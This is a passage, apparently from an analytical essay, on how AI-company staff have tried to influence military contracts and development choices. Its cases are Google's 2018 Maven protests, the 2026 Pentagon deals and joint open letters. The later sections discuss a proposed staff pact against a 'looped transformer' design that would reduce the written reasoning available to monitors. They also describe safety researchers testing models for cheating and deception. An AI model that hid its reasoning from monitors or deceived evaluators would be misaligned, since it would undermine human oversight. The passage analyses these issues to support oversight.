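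The directors' private messages from Monday night and Tuesday would help most in judging whether the letter decided the outcome. If the directors discussed how many people would actually leave, the staff were probably decisive. If they mainly discussed lawsuits, funding or computing power, the investors deserve more of the credit. Legal advice from those days would show whether the board thought an investor could win in court.

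Microsoft's hiring records could show how many employees had taken steps to accept its offer before the settlement, which would be a better measure of p than the number of signatures. Researchers could also compare when each person signed with the value of the shares they could sell in the tender offer. If people with nothing to sell signed as early as those with millions at stake, the share sale probably wasn't the main reason staff signed.

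Early drafts of the letter would help check Shontell's report about the venture firm and show whether staff had begun collecting names before Nadella's announcement. Scott's email suggests that many had already decided to leave by then, so the board might have faced mass resignations even without the letter. If so, the letter would have added a count of signatories that the directors could not easily dismiss.

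## Google, 2018 to 2026: do concessions to staff last?

OpenAI's staff wanted their chief executive back, and once he returned, the company had little left to go back on. The concessions Google's staff won in 2018 were less secure. Google agreed to leave a military programme and promised limits on what it would build, but a company must decide again whether to keep such a promise each time a customer asks for work beyond the limits.

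### Project Maven and the staff revolt

Project Maven used machine learning to analyse the Pentagon's drone footage. This kind of software learns from labelled images to recognise objects such as vehicles, so analysts can check what it flags and skip hours of empty footage. According to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Google supplied AI for the analysis, which was part of the military's process for choosing targets.

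Most staff outside Google's cloud unit learned of the contract only in February 2018, five months after the company signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, and many colleagues feared that the software would single out people to kill. The AI Now Institute quotes Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research Group, as saying that if Google could do this without dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line".

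Management then lost some of its staff's trust. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told employees the contract was worth $9 million. According to later reports, Google expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million. In June she admitted her information had been wrong. She said she had held back a correction because it would have leaked and started another round of press coverage. Tyler Breisacher, a developer who had left in April over Maven, complained about the lack of clear communication as well as the use of Google's software.

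By June, over 4,000 employees had signed a petition against Maven, which Bloomberg put at roughly 5% of full-time staff. A dozen people resigned in May, according to iTWire. Google gave in even though few of its employees had signed or resigned.

### Nine engineers and the air gap

The clearest work refusal on record at a frontier AI company happened in the same months, over an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Cloud companies normally keep several customers' data on the same server, but with an air gap, a government agency has its own hardware and knows exactly where its data is. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military contracts.

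In early 2018, a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division, known to colleagues as the Group of Nine, refused to work on a feature. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature, one person told Bloomberg. Another said the group had managed to reduce the feature's scope. Either way, the engineers stayed in their jobs and won a concession on the work they had refused.

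This is surprising because the feature was not very hard to build, and Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. In the bargaining condition, L looks small, but C was small too, since Google could return to the feature later. Overruling nine respected engineers might also have drawn many more people into the dispute. Hölzle may also have been unusually sympathetic. In 2013, he voiced support for several engineers who threatened to resign over claims that Google had helped government surveillance.

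The engineers' refusal probably had more effect as an example to other staff than as a delay to the work. Current and former employees described it as a catalyst for the larger protests. That fits Granovetter's model, in which a few people who are willing to go first can bring in many others. The employees spoke anonymously and may have given the engineers too much credit.

In June 2018, it was already unclear whether Google still planned to build the air gap. The Next Web reported that in 2026 staff were objecting to a plan to put Google's models on air-gapped classified networks. By then the company had evidently found some way to serve customers who use such networks.

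### What Google gave up in 2018

Google said it would not renew the Maven contract. On 7 June it published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google probably would not have left Maven without pressure from its staff. It had hoped the $15 million contract would grow to $250 million, so it presumably meant to keep the work. Google's cloud staff had also said internally that Maven was speeding up the company's progress towards a higher federal security certificate, which Amazon and Microsoft already had. At OpenAI, investors wanted the same thing as the staff, but no comparable group seems to have been pushing Google to leave Maven.

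The Maven contract was a small loss. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth over $10 billion, might have been a much larger one. Turner writes that the Principles led Google to drop its bid for JEDI later in 2018, but without the certificate and the air gap, Google might have struggled to win parts of it anyway. If Google had a one in ten chance of winning (an invented figure), it gave up $1 billion in expected revenue, four times the highest estimate for Maven.

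The Principles banned only some kinds of military work, though some staff had hoped for an end to all of it. Google kept pursuing other Pentagon cloud contracts. It has since won a share of a $9 billion contract and supplied its Gemini model to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web.

Palantir and other contractors took over the Pentagon's Maven work, Transformer reports. Until recently, they included Anthropic, whose limits on military use Google's staff later asked Google to copy. Palantir's Maven system now uses AI to help military personnel identify possible targets faster, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

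### The end of the weapons pledge

Google then made another revolt harder to organise. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Staff in the United States formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, has never recognised it for collective bargaining, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*. In 2024 Google dismissed more than two dozen people after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel.

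In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They were about 5% of the lab's staff, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. About the same share of Google's whole staff had signed the Maven petition. The DeepMind signers also wanted a review of military customers' use of the lab's technology and a new governance body. They argued that the contracts broke the AI Principles, so the 2018 concession had at least given them a published standard to hold Google to. Google took no decisive action in response.

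On 4 February 2025 Google removed its prohibitions on weapons and surveillance, almost six years and eight months after adopting them. Demis Hassabis, who then led DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He later explained that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments.

Hassabis also said, "Nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that they had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Turner is right about the text, because the new version drops the old one's list of things that Google would not do whatever the benefits. Hassabis's fear of hostile governments may be a good reason to change the Principles,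 but it doesn't show that they stayed the same.

The pledge was Google's own policy, so Google could easily remove it without the agreement of any customer, regulator or union. When DeepMind's founders sold the lab to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that no military would use its AI. That promise had not lasted either.

### Turner's attempt to enlist Jeff Dean

In February 2026, nearly a thousand Google workers signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and two of its agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, according to Writtenly Hub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Google said that immigration agents were merely using commercially available cloud services. Turner wrote to Hassabis, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of its cloud business,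 asking them to stop. None replied.

Turner had already concluded that Google would ignore another petition, or even the resignations of 100 ordinary research engineers. He thought ten people who were hard to replace, or perhaps just one, might be enough. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. By late February the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, so Turner wanted Dean to persuade Pichai to refuse.

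Turner organised a petition asking Dean to act, and about 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed it within a day or two. Several senior employees signalled that they would confront Pichai if Dean did. In terms of the threshold model, they would act once one other person had, so Turner still needed someone to go first. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and he had lunch with Turner in March. Turner doesn't disclose what Dean told him, but he believes that Dean never threatened to leave.

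Turner reasons that a threat from Dean would have won at least some binding limits in the contract. That is plausible but hard to verify, because the contract would look the same if Dean had made a threat and Pichai had refused. Dean left Google in August 2026 to start a company with three colleagues, and Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them. But there is no public evidence that Dean left over the Pentagon contract, so his departure doesn't show whether a threat would have stopped the contract.

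Turner also spent holiday time writing a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It proposed that a seven-person body appointed by the chief scientist review military contracts. Management could overrule the body but would have to disclose doing so in a yearly report to all AI staff. Turner wanted this arrangement to be harder to dismantle quietly than the 2018 Principles. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received their assessment. Meanwhile, senior managers kept telling him that Google wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" contract.

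### The classified agreement of April 2026

In a letter to Pichai on 27 April, staff asked Google to reject all classified work, because the company can't see how anyone uses its models on a closed network. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by 4 May, and that some colleagues had never heard of it or of the contract Google signed on 27 April.

The contract says that Google's AI "should not" be used for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons unless people properly oversee and control it. But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and must help adjust its AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The wording reflects staff's concerns,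 but it is hard to see as a concession to them.

Google's replies were firm. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in an internal newsletter that the company strongly supported the "consensus" on lawful use of AI. He didn't mention that a deal was coming. A later memo said Google "proudly" worked with the US military. Management also reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only API access, meaning its software would send requests to Google's standard commercial models. Turner thinks this is misleading. He guesses that Google will install the models on servers inside a secure government network, where Google's staff can't monitor the requests.

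Some staff objected publicly under their own names. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to hold his job. He resigned in early October, about four months after Turner, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

### Sofia Liguori's sick-out

Liguori worked on electricity grids at DeepMind, a job that had little to do with weapons. She learned of Project Nimbus in 2024, when Google fired the American protesters. There was no movement in London for her to join at the time, and she considered not returning from maternity leave. Then a colleague who was leaving on ethical grounds put her in touch with people organising a union, and she stayed for another year to help them, according to HR NEWS.

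Liguori called her protest in April a "personal sick-out". In a sick-out, workers call in sick together instead of striking, but she acted alone. The Pentagon contract didn't depend on her project, so her absence disrupted almost nothing that mattered to the decision. In 2018, by contrast, the nine engineers refused as a group to do work that a military customer needed.

Liguori drew much the same conclusion when she said that staff should have gone on strike. Her last day was 20 October 2026, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare*. In her farewell letter she wrote that she had felt pressure at work to deny who she was or keep it private, and that no job was worth that.

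She told the BBC that her colleagues were afraid for their careers: "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak". Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns, prohibits retaliation, and reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI Principles, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. But another DeepMind engineer says they were unlawfully dismissed for internal criticism of Google's sales to the Israeli military and is taking legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*. Whether or not that claim succeeds, news of it could make colleagues less willing to join a strike.

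### What changed between 2018 and 2026

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Over 4,000, about 5% of staff | About 1,000, or 0.5% |
| Public resignations | About a dozen, mostly before Google gave in | At least three, all after Google had signed |
| Work refusal | Nine engineers, on a feature the military needed | One engineer, on an unrelated project |
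| Military business at stake | $15 million, perhaps $250 million later | Classified work, on top of a share in a $9 billion contract |
| Management's response | Admitted errors and changed course | Defended the deal |

Most staff are now in a weaker position in the labour market. Former and current employees told Fortune (2026) that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. Laura Nolan added that companies think AI may replace engineers. But Pichai's efforts to keep Dean suggest that the most sought-after researchers still have a lot of bargaining power. The people who could most easily have threatened Google in 2026 were therefore far fewer than the 4,000 who signed in 2018, and they included many senior managers.

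Refusing the Pentagon had also become more dangerous. Google lost some business when it left Maven, but when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the government designated it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google could reasonably fear the same, and it was also exposed to antitrust cases. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was only doing what its competitors did.

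These changes compound. Staff succeed when p > C/L, so if conceding becomes twice as expensive for the company and losing the staff hurts it half as much, management must think staff four times as likely to carry out their threat before it gives in. In 2026 p had probably fallen too, because a smaller share of the staff had signed.

Politics can't be the whole explanation, though. Google ignored the DeepMind letter and fired the Nimbus protesters in 2024, before Trump returned to office and before Anthropic's punishment. Management had already decided to be firmer. It may have learned from Maven that giving way to staff worries customers. In March 2026 some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after protests, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. Google therefore has a reason to show the Pentagon that staff can't undo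 another deal.

It was still possible to win concessions. When OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract in February, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock, who had seen only part of OpenAI's contract, thought it seemed to contain a guarantee against some mass surveillance that Google's lacked. Google's staff had less outside help. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan suspected that Google was hoping people had moved on after the row over OpenAI.

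The dispute may still have harmed Google. Fortune (2026) reported in August that delayed models, the loss of prominent staff and the public fight over defence contracts had left insiders wondering whether Google had lost its way in AI. By then, Hassabis had stopped running DeepMind and become its chairman. It is hard to say how much of this trouble came from the contracts.

### A block, a delay or a transfer

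After the staff's victory in 2018, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and it became a working targeting system. Google's departure may have delayed the programme, but there is no good evidence of how long the delay was.

Google's staff won a delay. The company gave up Maven and had stated limits on weapons work for more than six years, then removed the limits when it wanted to. That is a substantial result for a petition, a dozen resignations and a refusal to build one feature. An employee who mainly wanted not to build weapons got much of what she wanted for that period, but someone who wanted to keep the technology from the US military got very little.

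Google showed some restraint even after it dropped its ban on weapons work. On 11 February 2026, a year after dropping the ban, it told the government that it was leaving the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, following an internal ethics review. Staff petitioned Dean about two weeks later, so that campaign can't have caused the withdrawal. The review process may owe something to the 2018 concessions, but it applied to a project that was obviously about weapons, whereas a contract for "any lawful government purpose" names no particular use for reviewers to reject.

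Google's withdrawal in 2018 may also have slowed the classified deal. Google signed about two months after OpenAI, and the New York Times reported that the researchers' support for Anthropic had added to officials' worries that Google might back out again. Turner thinks he may have increased the Pentagon's hesitation. If so, staff delayed the deal a little by making Google look unreliable to the Pentagon, though they couldn't change Google's own position.

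### The DeepMind union drive

DeepMind's organisers are trying to get a concession that Google can't withdraw on its own. Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted to unionise in April, amid reports of the coming Pentagon deal, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*. In early May staff asked management to recognise that union and Unite as their joint representatives. One researcher told Fortune that a seat in ethics reviews, or even on Alphabet's board, could restore the leverage staff had lost.

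Talks about voluntary recognition went badly. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said management had passed the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and respected employees' right to make an informed decision about joining. The unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee in November. According to Bot Mutiny, if they succeed, recognition would cover roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles and the company would be legally required to respect it.

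The organisers hope that more than half of the London office's 1,200 employees will vote. That means at least 601 voters, of whom 301 could win the ballot. That would be far fewer people than signed the Maven petition, but they would still have an organisation after the news coverage ended. Two organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind's management was "timid" about opposing the union, whereas the company was firm over the Pentagon.

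They want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse particular projects on ethical grounds, especially technology for automated killing or surveillance. This would turn what the nine engineers did in 2018 into a right. Google could not delete it as easily as a line in its AI Principles, because a union could object. But it might not stop any contract, because Google could give the work to someone willing to do it, as it could have done with the air gap. The right would have more effect if so many people used it that Google ran short of willing engineers.

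## Joint action by employees of rival companies

When staff at one company refuse a project, a rival can take it over, as other contractors did with Project Maven. Staff at rival companies can try to prevent this by acting together. They signed two joint letters in 2026, and Scott Alexander has since proposed that they go further and refuse the same work.

### A game between two groups of staff

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each company did better by racing, whatever its rival did. Employees may see the choice differently, because they can care more about a danger than about winning.

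Suppose companies A and B could each build a model design that their staff think is dangerous. The numbers are invented. If one or both companies build it, both groups of staff lose 6 points, because the danger affects everybody. If only one company builds it, that company's staff also gain 3 points and the other company's staff lose another 4. The first number in each cell is the result for A's staff.

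| | B's staff refuse | B's staff build |
|---|---|---|
| A's staff refuse | 0, 0 | −10, −3 |
| A's staff build | −3, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B's staff refuse, A's staff get 0 by refusing and −3 by building, so they should refuse. If B's staff build, A's staff get −10 by refusing and −6 by building, so they should build. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both groups prefer that everyone refuses, but refusing makes sense only for people who expect the others to do the same. If r is the chance that B's staff refuse, A's staff should refuse when

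−10(1 − r) > −3r − 6(1 − r)

which gives r > 4/7, or about 57%. If each group put the chance at 50%, both would build a design that neither wants.

A conditional promise can fix this. Suppose A's staff say "we refuse if you refuse", and B's staff believe them. B's staff then choose between both groups refusing, which is worth 0 to them, and both building, which is worth −6. They refuse, and so do A's staff. Making the promise carries little risk for A's staff, since it doesn't bind them if B's staff build.

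The promise is less reliable if employees care a lot about winning. Suppose A's staff own so many shares that being the only company with the design is worth 8 points to them instead of 3. They would get 2 points by building alone, more than the 0 they get by keeping the promise, so they might make the promise and secretly break it. If d is the chance that B's staff find out in time to build the design too, cheating is worth an average of 2(1 − d) − 6d points, which is negative when d is above 25%. Employees with valuable shares can therefore make a pact, but they need a way to check on each other.

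A third company can make a pact to refuse a bad choice, even if A's and B's staff would both keep it. If company C is certain to build the design, they face the danger whatever they do. They get −10 each if both refuse and −6 each if both build, so the pact would make them worse off. If C has a probability q of building it, the pact gives them an expected −10q each, which is better than −6 as long as q is below 60%. This calculation leaves out the value of delay, which could justify a pact even if C will eventually build the design.

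### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The February letter was an attempt to raise r. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), it was meant to "create shared understanding and solidarity" while the Pentagon pressed Google and OpenAI to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. The signers asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to allow mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. Axios reported that the organisers described themselves as unaffiliated with any AI company or political group. About half of the first 450 signers gave their names.

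The signers didn't say in the letter what they would do if the leaders agreed to the Pentagon's terms. An OpenAI employee who read it learned that many people at Google shared her view, but not whether any of them would refuse the work.

The letter had 957 signatures by 4 March, according to *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (김, 2026) in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. Fortune's figure of nearly 900, published six days later, was probably out of date.

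### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI signed its own agreement on Friday 27 February, when the letter had barely started to spread. The Trump administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk hours earlier, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. This looks like what the signers had warned against.

The Decoder reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI staff the company was seeking a contract with the same limits Anthropic wanted. In its published answers about the deal, OpenAI maintained that the Pentagon could not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It cited the contract's wording, existing law, its technical safeguards, cloud-only deployment, and the involvement of its own staff. OpenAI also said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk.

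So the argument moved to whether the contract contained those limits. The deal led to the staff objections, resignation and customer boycott described earlier. Anthropic's Claude rose to number one in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Late on Monday 2 March, Altman posted a message, originally written for staff, that announced new clauses.

According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the new wording bars intentional use of the company's systems for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through commercially purchased personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not signed it.

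These clauses leave some room for argument. The ban covers only intentional surveillance, so an agency could claim that it had collected Americans' data by accident. The clause also begins with the qualifier "Consistent with applicable laws". The additions OpenAI described dealt with surveillance, so it still relied on the original terms for autonomous weapons.

Staff probably influenced the change, but it is hard to call them decisive. OpenAI was also losing customers, and the concession was fairly easy to make because the Pentagon said it already shared the aim. The number of signatures doesn't explain the outcome well either. When Engadget counted just over 450 names, almost 400 were from Google, which later signed a contract with apparently weaker limits. OpenAI had far fewer signers but changed its wording within three days, probably in part because customers can quickly cancel ChatGPT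 and were already leaving.

The signers also faced two problems that better coordination between Google and OpenAI would not have solved. The Pentagon had other suppliers, including xAI, which accepted similar terms, and the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing. In the game, a penalty of more than 6 points for each company that refuses would make it better to build, even if the two groups of staff trusted each other completely.

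### The brief supporting Anthropic

Employees of the rival companies acted together again in Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation. On 9 March, a group that included Jeff Dean asked a federal court in San Francisco for permission to file an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of people who are not parties to the case. The case had gone to Judge Rita Lin, and Anthropic had asked for a preliminary injunction, which would protect it during the case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers* (2026).

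More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the brief, Fortune reported. They signed in a personal capacity within ten days of the designation, and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's competitiveness in AI and beyond. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were quarrelling at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies", Fortune reported.

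The brief is poor evidence of leverage over management, because it put pressure on the government rather than the signers' employers, and OpenAI opposed the designation anyway. It does show that employees of competing companies can quickly agree on a detailed text and sign it by name, which a pact would require. According to 김, 199 founders, engineers and investors outside the two companies signed a separate letter asking the government to withdraw the designation and Congress to examine whether it was legal.

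### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the July letter, AI workers directly addressed the problem of rivals by asking the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

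Two OpenAI employees disagreed about what might follow the open letter by frontier lab employees. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development in the near future. Vie McCoy was "not in favor of stopping". Both comments appear in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, along with a critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Soares complained that a phrase like "address emerging risks" could mean today's security failures to a reader and human extinction to a signer. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and right. Such ambiguity would seriously weaken a pact, because everyone in a pact has to refuse the same thing.

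The letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers when it came out on 28 July. A launch-day copy of the list shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In total, 267 signers were anonymous. Senior signers include Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. thezvi noticed that xAI was missing. Jacob Coxon, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch also signed, and all three had left their companies within three months.

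The July letter's count rose to 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Willison, and later to 1,386. More than 80% of the final signers were on the list when it came out, whereas the February letter grew publicly from about 200 names to 957 in under a week. The organisers must have collected most of the July names privately. Bloomberg had already reported that a letter was circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Collecting names privately avoids much of the threshold problem that Granovetter described, because nobody has to be visibly first.

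The two companies with the most signers both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

### Signatures and headcount

The July percentages below come from Andrew Trask, who compared the public list with LinkedIn headcounts on launch day. thezvi reproduces his figures. The February rows combine Engadget's count with headcounts from Axios.

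| Letter and company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Google | Almost 400 | Nearly 200,000 | 0.2% |
| February, OpenAI | Over 50 | Under 10,000 | At least 0.5% |
| July, Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| July, OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| July, Google | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |

The two Google rows are hard to compare. If we count all of Alphabet's employees, the July share is only about 0.1%. Dividing by DeepMind's headcount isn't quite right either, because the signers included people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The February total also roughly doubled after Engadget's count.

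Trask's figures cast doubt on Jasmine Wang's estimate that the signers were 8–10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. Even 1,386 signatures would be only about 5% of the staff of the three companies he counted, and including the Meta employees who didn't sign would lower that share. Wang may have counted only some kinds of employee.

OpenAI gives the most useful comparison between the two letters. If its share of the February signatures stayed the same as the letter grew, roughly 110 of its employees signed. By October, 394 had signed the July letter, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni after OpenAI fired them. That is between three and four times as many, for a letter that the company endorsed and, according to Altman, helped to word. The company's approval probably isn't the only reason for the increase. OpenAI had disclosed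 the Hugging Face attack a week before the July letter came out, and staff may have been more worried than in February.

### The two letters as tests of leverage

The February letter was a test of employees' leverage because it asked the companies to turn down something they might want. OpenAI signed a deal anyway, then improved its terms, and Google signed two months later. The letter contained no threat, so the outcome shows only what about a thousand signatures can do without one, not what would have happened if the people who ran OpenAI's models had said they would stop work.

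The July letter could hardly test leverage because it asked nothing of the signers' employers, which put C in the bargaining condition close to zero. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. The 1,386 signatures show that many people were worried and felt safe saying so, but a company that welcomes a request to the government might still reject a demand made of itself. A better test would ask the same people to support a demand that their employers found inconvenient.

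The statement may still have made later joint action easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Anyone considering a pact can now see that more than a thousand people agree on the problem, and can look up most of them by name.

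### What followed the July letter

Neither staff letter delayed a model, but the US government had already shown that it could restrict individual companies. Nolan reported that in the two months before the letter, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Companies have taken most of the visible steps since July. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had let in the independent evaluators they promised in September, but had not given them the full employee-like access they had offered, partly to protect their intellectual property (thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In late November, OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time, and proposed perplexity as a measure that could help with pacing (thezvi, *AI #196*). Perplexity measures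 how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Amodei then published a second essay on pacing, which set out five elements he wanted in US legislation (thezvi, *AI #197*).

A shared measure of progress is one of the technical tools the signers had asked for. But a company publishing its own figures falls far short of an international effort backed by the US government, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra during the same weeks. It is also unclear how much the letter contributed to any of these steps, because the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation were pushing the companies in the same direction.

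Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, he is in something like the assurance game, and a wide enough agreement could win him over. Otherwise, his staff would have to force him to pause.

### Alexander's proposed pact

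Alexander's example in Astral Codex Ten concerns a "looped transformer", a variant of the type of neural network behind current language models. It runs its internal calculations through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its reasoning before it produces any text, which would leave less written reasoning for people to monitor.

Suppose OpenAI's leaders tell researchers to switch to this design, and an organised group of them objects. Altman replies that Anthropic will build it first if OpenAI doesn't. The group then asks organised staff at Anthropic whether they would strike if their company built it. If they say yes, Altman's argument no longer works, and neither company has to worry about the other racing ahead. Competition law may limit such a deal.

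In terms of the bargaining condition, the pact reduces C. Suppose, with invented figures, that giving up the design would cost OpenAI $500 million if Anthropic built it and $50 million if Anthropic didn't. If v is the chance, in OpenAI's view, that Anthropic's staff will hold their company back, then in millions of dollars

C = 500 − 450v

In the earlier example, management saw a one in four chance that twelve researchers would leave, so the threat had an expected cost of $90 million. That threat would work only if v were above 91%. If management were certain the researchers would leave, the expected cost would be $360 million, and v would need to be only 31%. Support from Anthropic's staff can therefore make up for only a little doubt about OpenAI's own staff. If OpenAI's managers think their researchers are probably bluffing, the threat works only if the managers are almost sure that Anthropic's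 staff are serious.

### What would make the pact hold

The people who refuse should be the ones who design and train models, because the project could continue without the safety team. They would also need to define precisely what they were refusing. A ban on looped transformers wouldn't cover a different design with the same drawback, and monitorability can get worse in other ways. Tomek Korbak had been looking into a drop in the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra-class models before the company fired him. Staff might do better to agree on a test and refuse to work on any model that scored below a certain level.

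Each side also has to know what the other is doing. Anthropic's employees can't see OpenAI's research plans, and an OpenAI employee who described them could lose her job. Checking matters more if staff own valuable shares, as many at Anthropic presumably do, because they have a stronger reason to cheat. Independent evaluators working inside both companies could confirm that neither was building the design, without revealing anything else about their research. But they would need better access than thezvi thinks they have now.

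Mikita Balesni was already leading a less confrontational version of this when OpenAI dismissed him, through work between companies on commitments to prevent a loss of monitorability. Korbak and colleagues write that he was coordinating with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported the work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said publicly that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorable architectures". According to the three researchers, their work suffered when The Information reported on supposed new architectures at OpenAI. They deny being the source, but OpenAI maintains that they breached its trust.

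Whoever is right about the dismissals, the project seems to have relied heavily on one person at OpenAI who was allowed to talk to competitors. A staff pact would have the same weakness if all messages went through one organiser at each company. Having several would be safer, including some the company would find very hard to replace.

### Companies outside the pact

Alexander admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer. He hopes a deal between two groups of staff would give the rest of the industry a standard to follow, or give governments a starting point for rules. He thinks that in an extreme case, staff at two companies could negotiate the beginnings of a pause and force it on their employers, and a government could then include it in an international agreement.

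Meta is easier to bring in than DeepSeek, since 62 Meta employees had signed the July letter by the end of launch day and there is no similar sign of support at DeepSeek. In the game, staff should refuse only while they think the chance of an outsider building the design is below 60%, and a strong commercial advantage could quickly raise that chance above 60%. If DeepSeek needed a year to catch up, the pact would delay the design by a year. That delay could be very valuable if governments used it to agree on rules, but much less so if they did nothing.

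Staff could try out a pact before relying on it. For example, staff at both companies could ask their employers to publish results from the same monitorability test on the same day. The companies would give up little, and no one would have to strike. If staff at one company couldn't get their employer to agree, staff at the other would know not to count on them for anything harder.

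## Safety researchers and the step from evidence to decision

A pact against models that people can't monitor would depend on someone noticing that a model had become harder to monitor. At frontier AI companies, safety researchers do this job. They give a model tasks in which it could cheat or deceive, read the records of what it did and try to find out why. They are usually the first to see misalignment evidence, meaning test results or incident records showing that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their findings go into safety reports and inform release decisions, but they usually can't stop a release themselves.

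### From test result to release decision

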